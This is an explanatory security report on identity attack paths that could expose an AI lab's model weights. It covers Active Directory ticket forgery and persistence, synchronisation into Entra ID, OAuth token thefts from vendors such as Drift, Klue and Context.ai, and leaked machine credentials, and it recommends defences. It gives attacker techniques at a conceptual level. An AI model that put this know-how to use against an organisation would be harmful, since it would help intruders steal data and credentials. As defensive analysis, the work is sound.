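Many accounts in Entra ID are copies of accounts in Active Directory, an older directory on the company's own network. An attacker who controls Active Directory may be able to sign in to the company's Entra ID tenant as an employee, without finding a flaw in Microsoft's platform or calling a help desk to trick its staff.

The older directory is usually Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the users, computers and permissions on a company network. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes it as the most widely used system of its kind in the world. Companies divide it into domains, each with its own accounts and computers. Servers called domain controllers store each domain's database and check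 its logins.

### One ticket exchange

People usually log in to a domain through Kerberos, a protocol that uses encrypted tickets where OpenID Connect uses signed tokens. Suppose an engineer opens a folder on a file server. Microsoft's *How the Kerberos Version 5 Authentication Protocol Works* describes the exchange:

1. The engineer types a password. The laptop turns it into a key and uses the key to prove to a domain controller that the engineer knows the password.
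2. The domain controller sends back a ticket-granting ticket, which does the same job as the identity provider's session cookie. It encrypts the ticket with a key that comes from the password of a built-in account, krbtgt, so only domain controllers can read it.
3. The laptop returns this ticket and asks for access to the file server. The domain controller decrypts the ticket and trusts what it finds inside.
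4. The domain controller issues a second ticket, the service ticket, which lists the engineer's identifier and groups. It encrypts this one with the file server's key.
5. The file server decrypts the service ticket and uses the list of groups to decide whether to open the folder.

Tickets last up to 10 hours by default.

Domain controllers encrypt ticket-granting tickets with the krbtgt key, which in effect makes it the domain's signing key. Microsoft's *Active Directory accounts* calls the krbtgt password "the key from which all trust in Kerberos chains up to". Anyone who has the key can forge a ticket-granting ticket for any user, with membership of any group, and a domain controller will exchange it for genuine service tickets. The forged ticket is called a "golden ticket", which gave Golden SAML its name.

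This key is harder to protect than the signing keys of a modern identity provider. Kerberos uses the same secret to create and read a ticket, so every ordinary domain controller needs a copy, which is stored in the directory's database with everyone's password hashes. The agencies recommend changing the key every 12 months and after any suspected compromise (twice each time, because domain controllers keep the previous key).

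### How intruders gain lasting control of a domain

The agencies' guidance covers 17 techniques, roughly in the order intruders use them. Many of the early ones require only an ordinary account. In Kerberoasting, for example, the intruder requests a service ticket for an account that runs software. The domain controller encrypts that ticket with a key derived from the account's password, so the intruder can guess passwords offline until one decrypts it. If the account belongs to a domain administrator group, the intruder then controls the domain.

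The current web version of the guidance still has 17 techniques. The Australian Signals Directorate now also advises using AES encryption for these tickets, which slows each password guess. A better fix is to let Windows manage the account's password, which is then 120 characters long.

Once intruders have administrator rights, they try to make their access outlast the discovery of the break-in.

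| What the intruder does | What it gives them | Why resetting users' passwords may not remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the directory's secrets | Password hashes for every user and computer, and the krbtgt key | They can copy the new secrets too if they still have access |
| Forges tickets | Login as any user | The forgery depends on the krbtgt key |
| Misissues certificates | Login as the person named in the certificate | The certificate works until it expires or someone revokes it |
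| Alters permissions | A way back to administrator rights from an ordinary-looking account | The permissions don't depend on anyone's password |

An intruder can copy Active Directory's password hashes without breaking into a domain controller. Domain controllers keep each other up to date through replication, so an intruder whose account has replication rights can request the hashes as if they were another domain controller. They can also take the database file, or an old backup of it from a poorly protected file share. Where the company still allows NTLM, an older login protocol, the intruder can log in with a stolen hash without first recovering the password, so a long password is no protection.

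The database also contains a backup key that can decrypt data users have protected on their computers, such as saved passwords. Nobody can change this key, so if an intruder gets it, the only recovery Microsoft supports is to build a new domain and move everyone to it.

Intruders can also use certificates to keep their access with less risk of being noticed. Many companies run their own certificate authority, and a common configuration error lets any user request a login certificate in someone else's name. An intruder who steals the authority's private key can make such certificates without requesting them from the authority. Companies can at least keep this key in a hardware security module.

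Altered permissions are easy to overlook. Microsoft describes an object called AdminSDHolder, which holds the standard permissions for the most powerful accounts. A background process regularly copies these permissions onto the accounts, which overwrites any unauthorised changes. If an intruder adds their own account to the permissions on AdminSDHolder, the process will restore their access whenever a defender removes it from an individual account.

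Defenders can watch for replication requests from anything other than a domain controller, though the agencies warn that a skilled intruder may imitate a domain controller. They can also look for service tickets with no record of an earlier ticket-granting ticket, much like comparing accepted tokens with issued ones. This check doesn't catch an intruder who steals one server's key and forges service tickets for that server, because the domain controllers aren't involved. Only that server has a record of the forged tickets being used, and companies collect logs from ordinary servers less often.

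### The bridges to Entra ID

Companies that use both directories usually connect them with Entra Connect, software on a local server that copies users and groups to Entra ID. They also choose where to check passwords. The most common choice is password-hash synchronisation, in which Entra ID checks them against its own copy. Microsoft doesn't send the local hash itself to the cloud. The server first scrambles it again:

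```
local hash = MD4(password)
cloud hash = PBKDF2(local hash + random salt, 1,000 rounds)
```

Nobody can reverse the second step, so a thief who gets only the cloud hash can't use it to log in to the local network. Companies that use Entra Domain Services, Microsoft's hosted version of Active Directory, are an exception. Sophos' *Dumping NTHashes from Microsoft Entra ID* describes how an attacker could recover their local hashes. Microsoft confirmed the finding in January 2023 but called it expected behaviour.

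With pass-through authentication, Entra ID forwards each password to an agent on a local server, which checks it against Active Directory. With federation, Entra ID accepts SAML assertions from a local AD FS server. Some companies also use Seamless SSO, which lets a computer on the local network log its user in to Entra ID with a Kerberos ticket.

| Bridge | Can an intruder who controls the local side enter the cloud as someone else? | Can an intruder who controls the tenant enter the local network as someone else? |
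|---|---|---|
| Password-hash synchronisation | Yes, by changing the person's local password, but Entra ID can still demand a second factor | Only if the company lets password resets in the cloud change local passwords |
| Pass-through authentication | Yes, by making the agent approve any password, but Entra ID can still demand a second factor | Possibly, by adding an agent that records passwords |
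| Federation | Yes, with a forged assertion, which can also claim that the person passed a second factor | Not through this bridge |
| Seamless SSO | Yes, with a forged Kerberos ticket | Not through this bridge |

The risk is mostly that a compromise of the local network spreads to the cloud. Microsoft names federation and account synchronisation as the two main routes and recommends turning off federation where possible. Companies also need to change the Seamless SSO key by hand every 30 days, which Petri's *Stop Treating Entra Connect Like Middleware* says they easily forget to do.

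Control of Entra ID can also lead to control of Active Directory if a company runs its domain controllers as virtual machines in Azure. A Global Administrator could copy a domain controller's disk and take the directory's secrets from it.

The synchronisation server deserves as much protection as a domain controller because it stores credentials for both directories. Under password-hash synchronisation, its local account can request every password hash in the domain. In 2024 the agencies warned that the server's cloud account could set a Global Administrator's password. Microsoft has since restricted that account, but Tenable's *Despite recent security hardening, Entra ID synchronization feature remains open for abuse* finds that the synchronisation roles still have access to critical interfaces. A newer design replaces the account's password with an application identity, and Microsoft (2026)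 told customers to upgrade to a version with a dedicated application by 30 September 2026.

The server can also take over existing cloud accounts. In a "hard match", Entra ID links an incoming local account to a cloud account with the same stored identifier, and the local account then controls the cloud account, including its password. Nahum, writing for Semperis, calls abuse of this feature SyncJacking.

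Microsoft closed much of this route in 2026. It was due to start blocking hard matches to cloud accounts that hold Entra roles on 1 June, and Microsoft's *Whats New Archive* (2026) gives 1 July as the date from which Entra Connect could no longer remap accounts it had already matched. Microsoft enforces these rules in the cloud, so an intruder can't avoid them by running old software (Microsoft, 2026). First matches to "safe targets" still work, but Microsoft judges safety partly by whether an account has a privileged Entra role, and a researcher who can read model weights may not have one. A lab should therefore follow the agencies' advice to turn off both hard-match takeover and soft matching, which pairs accounts by details such as email address.

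### Storm-0501

Microsoft's *Storm-0501’s evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (August 2025) described how a criminal group moved from Active Directory into Entra ID. The victim was a large company whose subsidiaries each ran their own Active Directory domain. Trust relationships linked the domains, and several Entra Connect servers copied accounts to several Entra ID tenants.

Microsoft's report begins when Storm-0501 already had administrator rights in one domain. The group took over an Entra Connect server that had no security monitoring and used replication to copy password hashes. It then tried to log in to the first tenant with the passwords of several privileged users, but failed because it lacked their second factors.

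The group crossed into another domain, took over a second Entra Connect server and searched the tenant connected to it. It found a non-human Global Administrator account that was synchronised from Active Directory and had no second factor enrolled. The group changed the account's local password, and password-hash synchronisation, working as designed, soon copied the new one to Entra ID.

| Obstacle | What the group did |
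|---|---|
| Second factors in the first tenant | Failed, and moved to another tenant |
| Second-factor requirement in the second tenant | Enrolled its own, because the account had none |
| Rule that only computers joined to both directories could open the Azure portal | Tried different machines until it found a server that qualified |
| Storage closed to the internet | Opened it |
| Locks and policies against deletion | Removed many of them, but some policies held |
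| 90-day recovery period for deleted encryption keys | Encrypted the remaining data and deleted the key, which the victim could still recover |

The group used its Global Administrator role to add a federated domain it controlled, so that it could sign back in as almost any user. It made itself owner of every Azure subscription it could find, copied the company's data out, and then deleted the originals and the backups. It sent the ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from an employee's account.

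Multi-factor authentication stopped the group in one tenant, but one badly configured account let it into the other. The rule about computers only delayed the group, because it depended partly on Active Directory, which the group controlled. Microsoft blames part of the failure on patchy use of its own monitoring product, which it has an interest in selling, but the sequence of events points more strongly to identity controls.

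For an AI lab, the copying would be worse than the deletion. A lab can restore deleted weights from a backup that the intruder can't reach. A policy against deletion doesn't stop an intruder from reading files, and closing storage to the internet didn't help much either, since the tenant's administrator could open it again.

### Whether AI labs are exposed

A lab that started in the last decade may run little or no Active Directory. It could create its accounts directly in a cloud identity provider and give staff laptops that never join a domain. Labs publish little about their internal directories, so this is an inference from their age that outsiders can't check. A lab without Active Directory has no krbtgt key for an attacker to steal and needs no synchronisation server.

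An AI lab's business partners are more likely than the lab itself to have an Active Directory domain. A lab inside an older technology company may use the parent's accounts, and a company the lab buys may come with its own domain. Contractors who enter the lab's tenant as guests usually log in through their employer's identity system, which may depend on Active Directory. Data-centre operators may use Active Directory to manage their technicians' computers.

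The worst response to an acquisition would be to link the two companies' domains with a trust. Even a one-way trust, which is meant to let users of one domain into the other but not the reverse, exposes both domains because they share a password for it. An intruder who controls the domain that admits outside users can extract this password and use it to log in to the domain those users come from. The agencies conclude that domains are not security boundaries. A lab whose domain has a trust with any other domain should assume that an intruder in one can reach the other.

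These connections matter only if they give access to sensitive systems. A contractor's compromised domain is a modest problem if its guest accounts can open only one shared project, but a serious one if they can administer the training cluster. A lab could start by listing every outside directory whose administrators could log in as someone with access to the weights environment.

### Keeping the cloud independent of the local network

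The most important defence is to create every cloud administrator account in Entra ID itself and give no special rights there to any account synced from Active Directory. An intruder who takes over the domain then cannot use it to reset a cloud administrator's password. Microsoft's *Use cloud-only privileged accounts* rates the work as medium effort with little effect on daily tasks. This defence would have blocked the route Storm-0501 took to Global Administrator.

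Companies can easily miss some of the accounts they need to check. These include service accounts, as the Storm-0501 case shows, and the accounts of people who don't hold an administrator role but can activate one. Companies also need to check groups, because a synchronised account can inherit rights through nested groups. Microsoft also warns about groups whose membership is set automatically from details such as a person's department. If Active Directory supplies those details, whoever controls it can add people to the group. A lab should keep the group that grants read access to model weights entirely in the cloud and have someone approve each member.

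A separate account isn't enough if the administrator uses it on a computer that belongs to the domain, because domain administrators can install software on that computer that steals sessions. Microsoft therefore recommends that cloud administrators work only from computers managed in the cloud. It also advises against keeping emergency account credentials in a local password vault.

Every administrator should enrol a second factor before their account receives any rights, so that an intruder can't enrol one first. Companies that have to keep federation can set Entra ID to require its own second factor and ignore any second-factor check done by the local server.

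The lab should let only its most trusted administrators log in to the synchronisation server, and only from dedicated computers. Microsoft recommends storing the server's credentials in its security chip and allowing its cloud account to sign in only from known network addresses. The address restriction doesn't stop an intruder who works from the server itself.

Some older applications need Kerberos and can't move to the cloud. If a lab has only a few, it could keep them in a small domain with no connection to Entra ID. Their users would need a second login, and the lab would have to close two accounts when one of them leaves. With so few applications, that extra work seems worth it to remove the path from Active Directory into Entra ID.

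## Stolen and abused OAuth application access

An attacker who can't get into a company's directories can target its OAuth integrations, the outside applications that already have permission to read its data. Since August 2025, attackers have abused tokens from at least four vendors of such applications, and one of those thefts affected hundreds of organisations.

### From consent to a stored token

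Suppose an engineer connects a meeting summariser to their work calendar and documents:

1. The summariser sends the engineer's browser to the identity provider with a list of scopes, which are the permissions it wants, such as reading every document the engineer can open.
2. The engineer logs in, with a security key if the company requires one. The provider shows a consent page that lists the scopes, and the engineer clicks "Allow".
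3. The provider returns an authorization code, which the vendor's server exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.
4. The vendor stores the tokens so that it can fetch data later without the engineer. Agarwal (2026), in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, describes Google's version of this step.

When the access token expires, the vendor's server asks for a new one with a request like this:

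```
grant_type:     refresh_token
refresh_token:  (long random string)
client_id:      meeting-summariser
client_secret:  (the vendor's own secret)
```

The request contains no password, and the provider can't ask for a second factor because the engineer may not be present. The request comes from the vendor's server, which the company doesn't manage, so a rule that admits only managed laptops can't apply. The company's login rules protected only step 2. A thief who has the refresh token and the vendor's secret can send the same request, and an intruder inside the vendor's systems can often find both.

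Stolen access can also last a long time. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers end an application's access only after six months without use, and a few never do. A thief who keeps using a token therefore keeps it from expiring.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Salesloft sells Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Customers could connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records and support cases.

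Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' integrations. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft published these findings without explaining how the intruder got into either system or why the tokens were stored there.

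Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, according to *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025), but this figure is not a count of confirmed thefts.

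Larsen and colleagues think the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. After each export, the intruder searched the stolen records for Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store large datasets. Support cases are a good place to look for them because customers paste in whatever might help someone fix their problem.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and told Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen. A company that had relied on Salesloft's earlier statement may have left its other Drift tokens active until then.

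### What happened at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the theft from its own Salesforce account.

| August 2025 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | The intruder logs in with the Drift integration's credential and lists the types of record |
| 13th and 14th | They study how support cases work, count accounts and users, and look up Salesforce's limits on automated requests |
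| 16th, 19:28 | They count the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | They copy the text of the cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds, then delete the export job |
| 20th | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections, but Cloudflare doesn't yet know that this concerns it |
| 23rd | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The intruder got only the text, without attachments, but Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in it. These credentials let software control a customer's Cloudflare services. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no suspicious use.

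Cloudflare detected the 2023 Okta intruder itself, but it learned of the 2025 theft from its vendors, six days after the intruder exported the data. This is probably because the 2023 intruder took over employees' accounts, which Cloudflare watched closely, while the 2025 intruder used an approved integration that had permission to read the stolen records. Cloudflare concedes that logs of traffic between two outside companies are hard to collect. The integration was a chatbot for website visitors, which probably didn't need permission to export every support case.

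### Gainsight and Klue

Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage their customers, acknowledged on 3 September 2025 that it was one of the victims of the Drift theft, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In November, attackers used Gainsight's own connections to get into its customers' Salesforce data. Salesforce revoked all the tokens for Gainsight's applications and temporarily removed the applications from its marketplace, according to a Salesforce advisory that the blogger Dissent reproduced in *Threat actors have reportedly launched yet another campaign* (2025).

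ShinyHunters claimed to have reached 285 more Salesforce accounts this way, using secrets from the Drift theft. If that is true, data stolen in August led to thefts three months later from companies that may never have used Drift. To prevent this, victims of the Drift theft had to revoke the stolen Drift tokens and also find and replace every other secret in the stolen records.

The same thing happened in June 2026 to Klue, which sells information about business competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes how an intruder used an old GitHub token to add code to the service that runs Klue's integrations. The code collected customers' tokens. The GitHub token dated from a limited pilot in 2022, according to NHIMG, a site about machine identities. Salesforce noticed the activity and alerted Klue within a day.

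An extortion group claimed that the theft affected 195 of Klue's customers, but Klue has published no count. More than a dozen customers confirmed they were affected, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, a US financial regulator. Many were security companies, including Huntress and BeyondTrust, which was also a victim of the 2023 Okta breach. Extortion emails started arriving on 16 June, five days after the first activity that Datadog Security Labs observed.

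### One employee's AI tool at Vercel

For an AI lab, the theft at Vercel is a more important 2026 case than the one at Klue, although Klue had more confirmed victims. Vercel runs websites and applications for other companies. The attacker used one employee's OAuth token to reach Vercel's internal systems, whereas the Salesforce thefts mostly exposed business records.

The token came from Context.ai, whose AI Office Suite let AI agents work in a user's other applications. Malware infected Context.ai in about February 2026, according to Trend Micro. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment and shut the environment down. The company learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

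At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel itself was not a customer, so its security team had no contract to review and probably no reason to expect a warning from the vendor.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then entered an internal environment. There they decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and API keys. They got the ones that customers had not marked as sensitive, because Vercel stores those in a form it can turn back into plain text.

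A token that can read data doesn't automatically give control of an account, and Vercel doesn't explain how the attacker got from one to the other. The attacker could have read password-reset links in the employee's email. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

### Tricked consent and over-privileged applications

Attackers can also get tokens without breaking into a vendor, by persuading an employee to approve an application that the attackers control. The callers who targeted Salesforce users in 2025 did this. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) reports that in several cases the application posed as Data Loader, a genuine Salesforce tool. The employee logs in on the real page and approves a real consent request, so a passkey doesn't prevent the attack. The application can then act with that employee's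 permissions.

Some applications have far more access than their owners remember granting. In late 2023, the Russian state-sponsored group Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an account in an old Microsoft test tenant and took over a test application there that had privileged access to Microsoft's corporate systems. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that the group had created new applications and used the test application to grant them access to company mailboxes, including those of senior executives.

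### How well the controls work

Few controls help against all of these attacks.

| Control | Tokens stolen from an approved vendor | Employee tricked into consent | Takeover of an over-privileged application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only administrators can consent | No effect | Blocks it, unless the caller tricks an administrator | Little effect, because the application already has access |
| Narrow permissions | Limits what the thief can read | Helps only if the employee has little access | Removes the excess access |
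| Limits on source addresses | Blocks use from other addresses | Works only if the limit covers new applications | Blocks use from other addresses, unless the attacker can change the limit |
| Expiry and regular replacement | Ends the access, unless the thief is still inside the vendor | Ends the access if the employee has to approve again | Little effect if the attacker can create new credentials |
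| Inventory of applications | Finds integrations that nobody needs | Finds the malicious application afterwards | Finds the excess access |

#### Administrator-only consent

Google Workspace and Entra ID both let a company stop employees from approving applications themselves. This would probably have prevented the breach at Vercel, where, according to Context.ai, the settings appear to have let an employee grant broad permissions. Administrators would still approve Drift and other integrations that the company has chosen to buy.

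Requiring approval for applications makes employees wait, and some will use a personal account instead, which the company can't see. An administrator can also approve an application for everyone, which may turn a request for one mailbox into access to all of them. A lab should let administrators approve an application for a named group, and should allow approval for the whole company only rarely and with two people signing off.

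#### Narrow permissions

Applications often ask for more data than they need. Li and colleagues examined 62 applications from Google's marketplace and judged that 50 (81%) requested excessive access. They inferred each application's needs from its description, so they may have misjudged some applications, but the share is high enough that such errors would hardly change the conclusion.

Developers are only partly to blame for requesting too much access, because providers offer few narrow scopes. Li and colleagues give the example of a travel feature that needs only flight confirmations but has to request access to all of a user's email. A company can limit an integration's access by creating a separate account for it and sharing only the necessary folders or records with that account. Even a scope that covers everything the account can open then exposes only what was shared. Cloudflare also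 advises companies never to connect a vendor through an administrator's account.

Most applications don't need permanent access either. Seven of the 62 needed data only at installation, 36 needed it only when the user did something, and 19 needed it on a schedule. Li and colleagues built a system that keeps the provider's tokens on the user's own device, filters the data there and passes on only what the application has declared it needs. A vendor using this system would not hold standing access to all of a customer's email, so an intruder could not steal that access from the vendor.

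The system can't support applications that must respond to other people while the user is offline. Fewer than 3% of the applications investigated were like this, but one was a tool that builds and tests software whenever a colleague changes the code. An AI lab depends on such tools, so it would still need another way to protect them.

#### Limits on source addresses

A company can configure Salesforce to accept an integration's token only from the vendor's network addresses, much as Okta restricted its own tokens. Ampcus Cyber's *New Campaign Targeting Salesforce Customer Data via Gainsight-Published Apps* reports that Salesforce discovered the Gainsight thefts through calls from addresses that weren't on the approved list. Blocking such calls is better than only flagging them.

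But the list of allowed addresses has to be short. Drift ran on Amazon's cloud, and the intruder's first four days of activity in Cloudflare's Salesforce account came from an Amazon address. A rule that admitted any Amazon address would have let the intruder in. Address limits also fail if the intruder can send requests from inside the vendor's systems. Someone able to add code to Klue's integration service might have done this.

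#### Expiry and replacement

After the Drift theft, Cloudflare disconnected all its Salesforce integrations, gave them new secrets and began replacing those secrets every week. The intruder had spent about four and a half days in its Salesforce account before the export. If Cloudflare had already been replacing the Drift credential weekly, on a day unrelated to the attack, the chance of a replacement falling in that period would have been:

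4.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 64%

That assumes the old credential stops working immediately and the intruder can't steal the new one. An intruder who expected weekly replacement could also skip the exploration and start with the export, which took less than four minutes. Short lifetimes are more useful against forgotten credentials, like the four-year-old token at Klue.

#### Inventories and Microsoft's July 2026 changes

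In July 2026, Microsoft announced additions to Defender, its security-monitoring product, for companies that use Salesforce. Defender now lists the applications connected to Salesforce with their permissions, and flags any that have especially powerful permissions or have gone unused for 90 days or more. It gives each application a risk score from 0 to 100, and a company can set a score that triggers an alert or an automatic action. Customers who also have Salesforce's event-monitoring product get activity data in near real time.

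These changes address a real weakness, since Microsoft found that the thefts often looked like an integration's normal work and didn't produce the unusual logins that security teams watch for. One new alert warns when a connected application starts working from a new address. At Cloudflare, such an alert could have come on 12 August, more than four days before the export. If a thief starts copying data at once, only an automatic block would be fast enough.

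Most of the changes cover Salesforce, so a lab would need similar lists for its chat, documents and code. It should build these lists from the permissions its systems have granted rather than from its vendor contracts, because a list of contracts would have missed Context.ai.

### What a stolen token could reach at an AI lab

Few integrations need access to model weights, but many can read the services where researchers discuss them. Klue's product connected to Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint and Zoom as well as Salesforce. At a lab, tokens for the same services could expose research plans, experimental results and meeting recordings. Like weights, these can't be taken back once stolen, and they could help a competitor train a similar model. In October 2026, a security startup got into some of Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

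Secrets in those messages and documents could give a thief access to other systems. Engineers debugging a problem may paste an access key into a chat or a ticket, as Cloudflare's customers did. The Drift intruder searched stolen data for such secrets. A lab can reduce this risk by scanning its own chat, documents and tickets for secrets and replacing any it finds. Scanning won't find a secret in an unfamiliar format, so keys to the weights environment should not work from outside it.

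The most dangerous token is one that can change code. A thief who stole a coding assistant's or build tool's token with write access to a repository could alter a program that later runs in the weights environment. The altered program could then read the weights with its existing permissions. The attacks on vendors show that this is practical. The intruder at Salesloft set up automated workflows through the company's GitHub account, and the intruder at Klue used a single GitHub token to put new code into a running service.

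A lab should therefore keep any outside integration from approving or deploying code that runs in the weights environment. It could still let a coding assistant suggest changes, as long as two employees review each one and a system the assistant can't control deploys it. For tools that need broad access to sensitive code, the lab could run the software on its own servers so that no vendor holds a token. Context.ai now sells its enterprise product this way. The lab would have to patch and monitor the software itself, which is probably worth the effort for a few tools but not for every calendar assistant.

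## Service accounts, API keys and other machine identities

Software reads a lab's model weights far more often than people do. Training jobs save new copies as they run, and inference servers, which answer users' requests, load the weights each time they start. Evaluation and backup systems read them too. A thief who wants the weights may therefore get more from an inference server's credentials than from a researcher's.

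Software logs in with machine identities, which are accounts, keys or certificates issued to a program rather than a person. Single sign-on and second factors don't cover most of them. A server may restart when nobody is there to type a password or touch a security key, so companies give it a credential that works without either. When an employee leaves, disabling their account may not cancel the keys they created for software.

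Machine identities also appeal to intruders because they don't depend on any person's account. Microsoft (2026) describes how a group it calls Storm-2949 tried to add its own credentials to a service principal, an application's account in Entra ID. Those credentials would have kept the group's access alive even if the victim had reset every stolen user account. The attempt failed only because the group lacked the necessary permissions.

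### Four kinds of machine credential

The simplest machine credential is a static key, such as an API key. It is a long random string that works until somebody cancels it, and the company has to store it wherever the program runs.

An instance role removes the need to store a key. The cloud provider knows which servers it is running, so a program can request a temporary credential from a special address available inside its server. By default, other programs on that server can usually request one too, so a lab shouldn't run untrusted code on the same server as a program that reads weights.

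Workload identity federation gives temporary credentials to software that runs outside the cloud. Another system signs a token that identifies the running program, and the cloud exchanges that token for a credential.

SPIFFE is an open standard that gives each program a name and a short-lived certificate, wherever it runs. SPIRE, open-source software that implements the standard, runs an agent on each machine. The agent identifies the program requesting a certificate, for example by its container or user account, before supplying it. As with a device-bound token, a copied certificate is useless without the matching private key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) recommends that companies move to this kind of system as quickly as possible, even though GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked keys.

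| Credential | Typical lifetime | Place of storage | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | Until someone cancels it | Files, environment variables and build settings, often in several copies | The program's access, from any machine unless the company restricts it |
| Instance role | 1 to 24 hours | The server's memory | The same access until expiry, and fresh credentials while they can run code on the server |
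| Workload identity federation | Minutes for the token, often an hour for the cloud credential | The job's memory | The same access until expiry |
| SPIFFE certificate | Often an hour | The program's memory, with its private key | The program's identity until expiry, if they copy the key too |

Even an hour is a long time for a thief to be able to read weights, so a lab should also make credentials for the weights environment work only from its own network.

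### One exchange, from build token to cloud credential

A build system turns source code into finished programs and often installs them. Suppose a lab's build system needs to upload a new version of its inference software to cloud storage:

1. In advance, an administrator tells the cloud to accept tokens from the build system. The administrator also creates a role that can write to one storage folder, and sets a condition on who may use it.
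2. An engineer's change reaches the repository's main branch after review, and the build system starts a job.
3. The build system signs a token that describes the job and gives it to the job.
4. The job sends the token to the cloud and asks for the role.
5. The cloud fetches the build system's public key, verifies the signature and checks the issuer, audience and expiry. It then compares the subject with the administrator's condition.
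6. The cloud returns a credential that lasts one hour, and the job uploads the software.

The token might contain these fields, with the subject in the style that GitHub's build system uses:

```
{
  "iss": "builds.example",
  "sub": "repo:lab/inference:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "aud": "cloud.example",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796461500
}
```

The build system doesn't need to store a cloud key, so there is none to leak. Security now depends heavily on the condition in step 1. Administrators often put an asterisk, which matches any text, in that condition to avoid writing a separate one for each repository.

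| Condition on the subject | Jobs that can get the credential |
|---|---|
| `repo:lab/inference:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch of one repository |
| `repo:lab/inference:*` | Jobs on any branch of that repository, including code that nobody has reviewed |
| `repo:lab/*` | Jobs in every repository the lab owns |
| `repo:lab*` | Jobs in the lab's repositories and in those of any outsider whose account name starts with "lab" |
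| No condition | Jobs belonging to any customer of the build service |

The third condition lets an intruder who can change a forgotten demo repository get the same credential as the inference team. The fourth lets an outsider who opens an account called "lab-tools" get a credential for the lab's cloud by running a job there. The signature is genuine in both cases. The mistake is similar to letting an application admit any Entra ID tenant. A lab can test for it by requesting the role from a repository that shouldn't have access.

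Even the strictest condition doesn't help if hostile code runs inside a permitted job. On 11 May 2026, attackers extracted tokens of this kind from the memory of machines running GitHub's build jobs, according to Pellera (2026). They used the tokens to compromise software packages from several companies, including the AI developer Mistral, without stealing any stored credential. A lab can reduce this risk by building in one job and uploading in another, so code downloaded from outside never runs in the job that can request the credential.

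The cloud now also trusts the build system's signing key, so anyone who can use that key can forge a token that names the right repository and branch. On a hosted build service, the key may sign tokens for many customers, and the lab can't replace it. For code that runs in the weights environment, a lab could run its own build system and protect its signing key as carefully as the identity provider's.

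### How many keys leak, and how long they work

Two companies published large counts of leaked credentials in 2026. Both sell tools for finding such credentials, but they explain their methods in enough detail to show why their totals differ so much.

| | GitGuardian | Truffle Security |
|---|---|---|
| What it searched | New public commits (saved code changes) on GitHub in 2025 | A snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories, completed in August 2025 |
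| What it counted | Strings its software identified as secrets, with extra checks on patterns prone to false alarms | Unique credentials that still worked when tested on 27 and 28 July 2026 |
| Result | 28.65 million, up 34% in a year | 543,699 |
| Main gap | Many of the secrets may not work | It leaves out older versions of files and side branches |

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports a median age of 784 days for the working credentials. It dates each leak from the last change to the file, so the true ages may be greater. The largest group was 69,041 credentials for Google Cloud service accounts. These figures don't show what share of leaked keys owners cancel, because the count includes only credentials that still worked.

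GitGuardian retested leaked credentials it had confirmed were working at the time of the leak, and found that 64% of those from 2022 still worked four years later. The figures were 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Owners who don't cancel a key in the first year therefore seem unlikely to do it later. Replacing a key can break the programs that use it, and after a few years perhaps nobody knows which programs those are.

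Large technology companies have this problem too. In May 2026, someone used secrets stolen from Microsoft's build jobs to publish malicious software packages. Microsoft apparently never replaced those secrets. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 Microsoft repositories.

GitHub now blocks developers from publishing secrets it recognises, unless they override the block. Truffle Security credits this with roughly halving the rate at which those types of secret leak. But 51.8% of the working credentials Truffle Security found are of types that the default settings don't block, such as database connection strings. GitHub also reports many leaked tokens to the companies that issued them, but those companies don't have to cancel the tokens.

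A lab's internal code is probably a bigger problem than its public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that collected secrets. Build machines made up 59% of those infected. At least 3,760 of the 33,185 different secrets still worked, and each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. A lab that deletes a key from one file may therefore leave seven copies behind, so it has to revoke the key as well.

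GitHub App keys can give software access to a company's code. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys that still worked, some with administrator access.

### AI agents that find and use leaked keys

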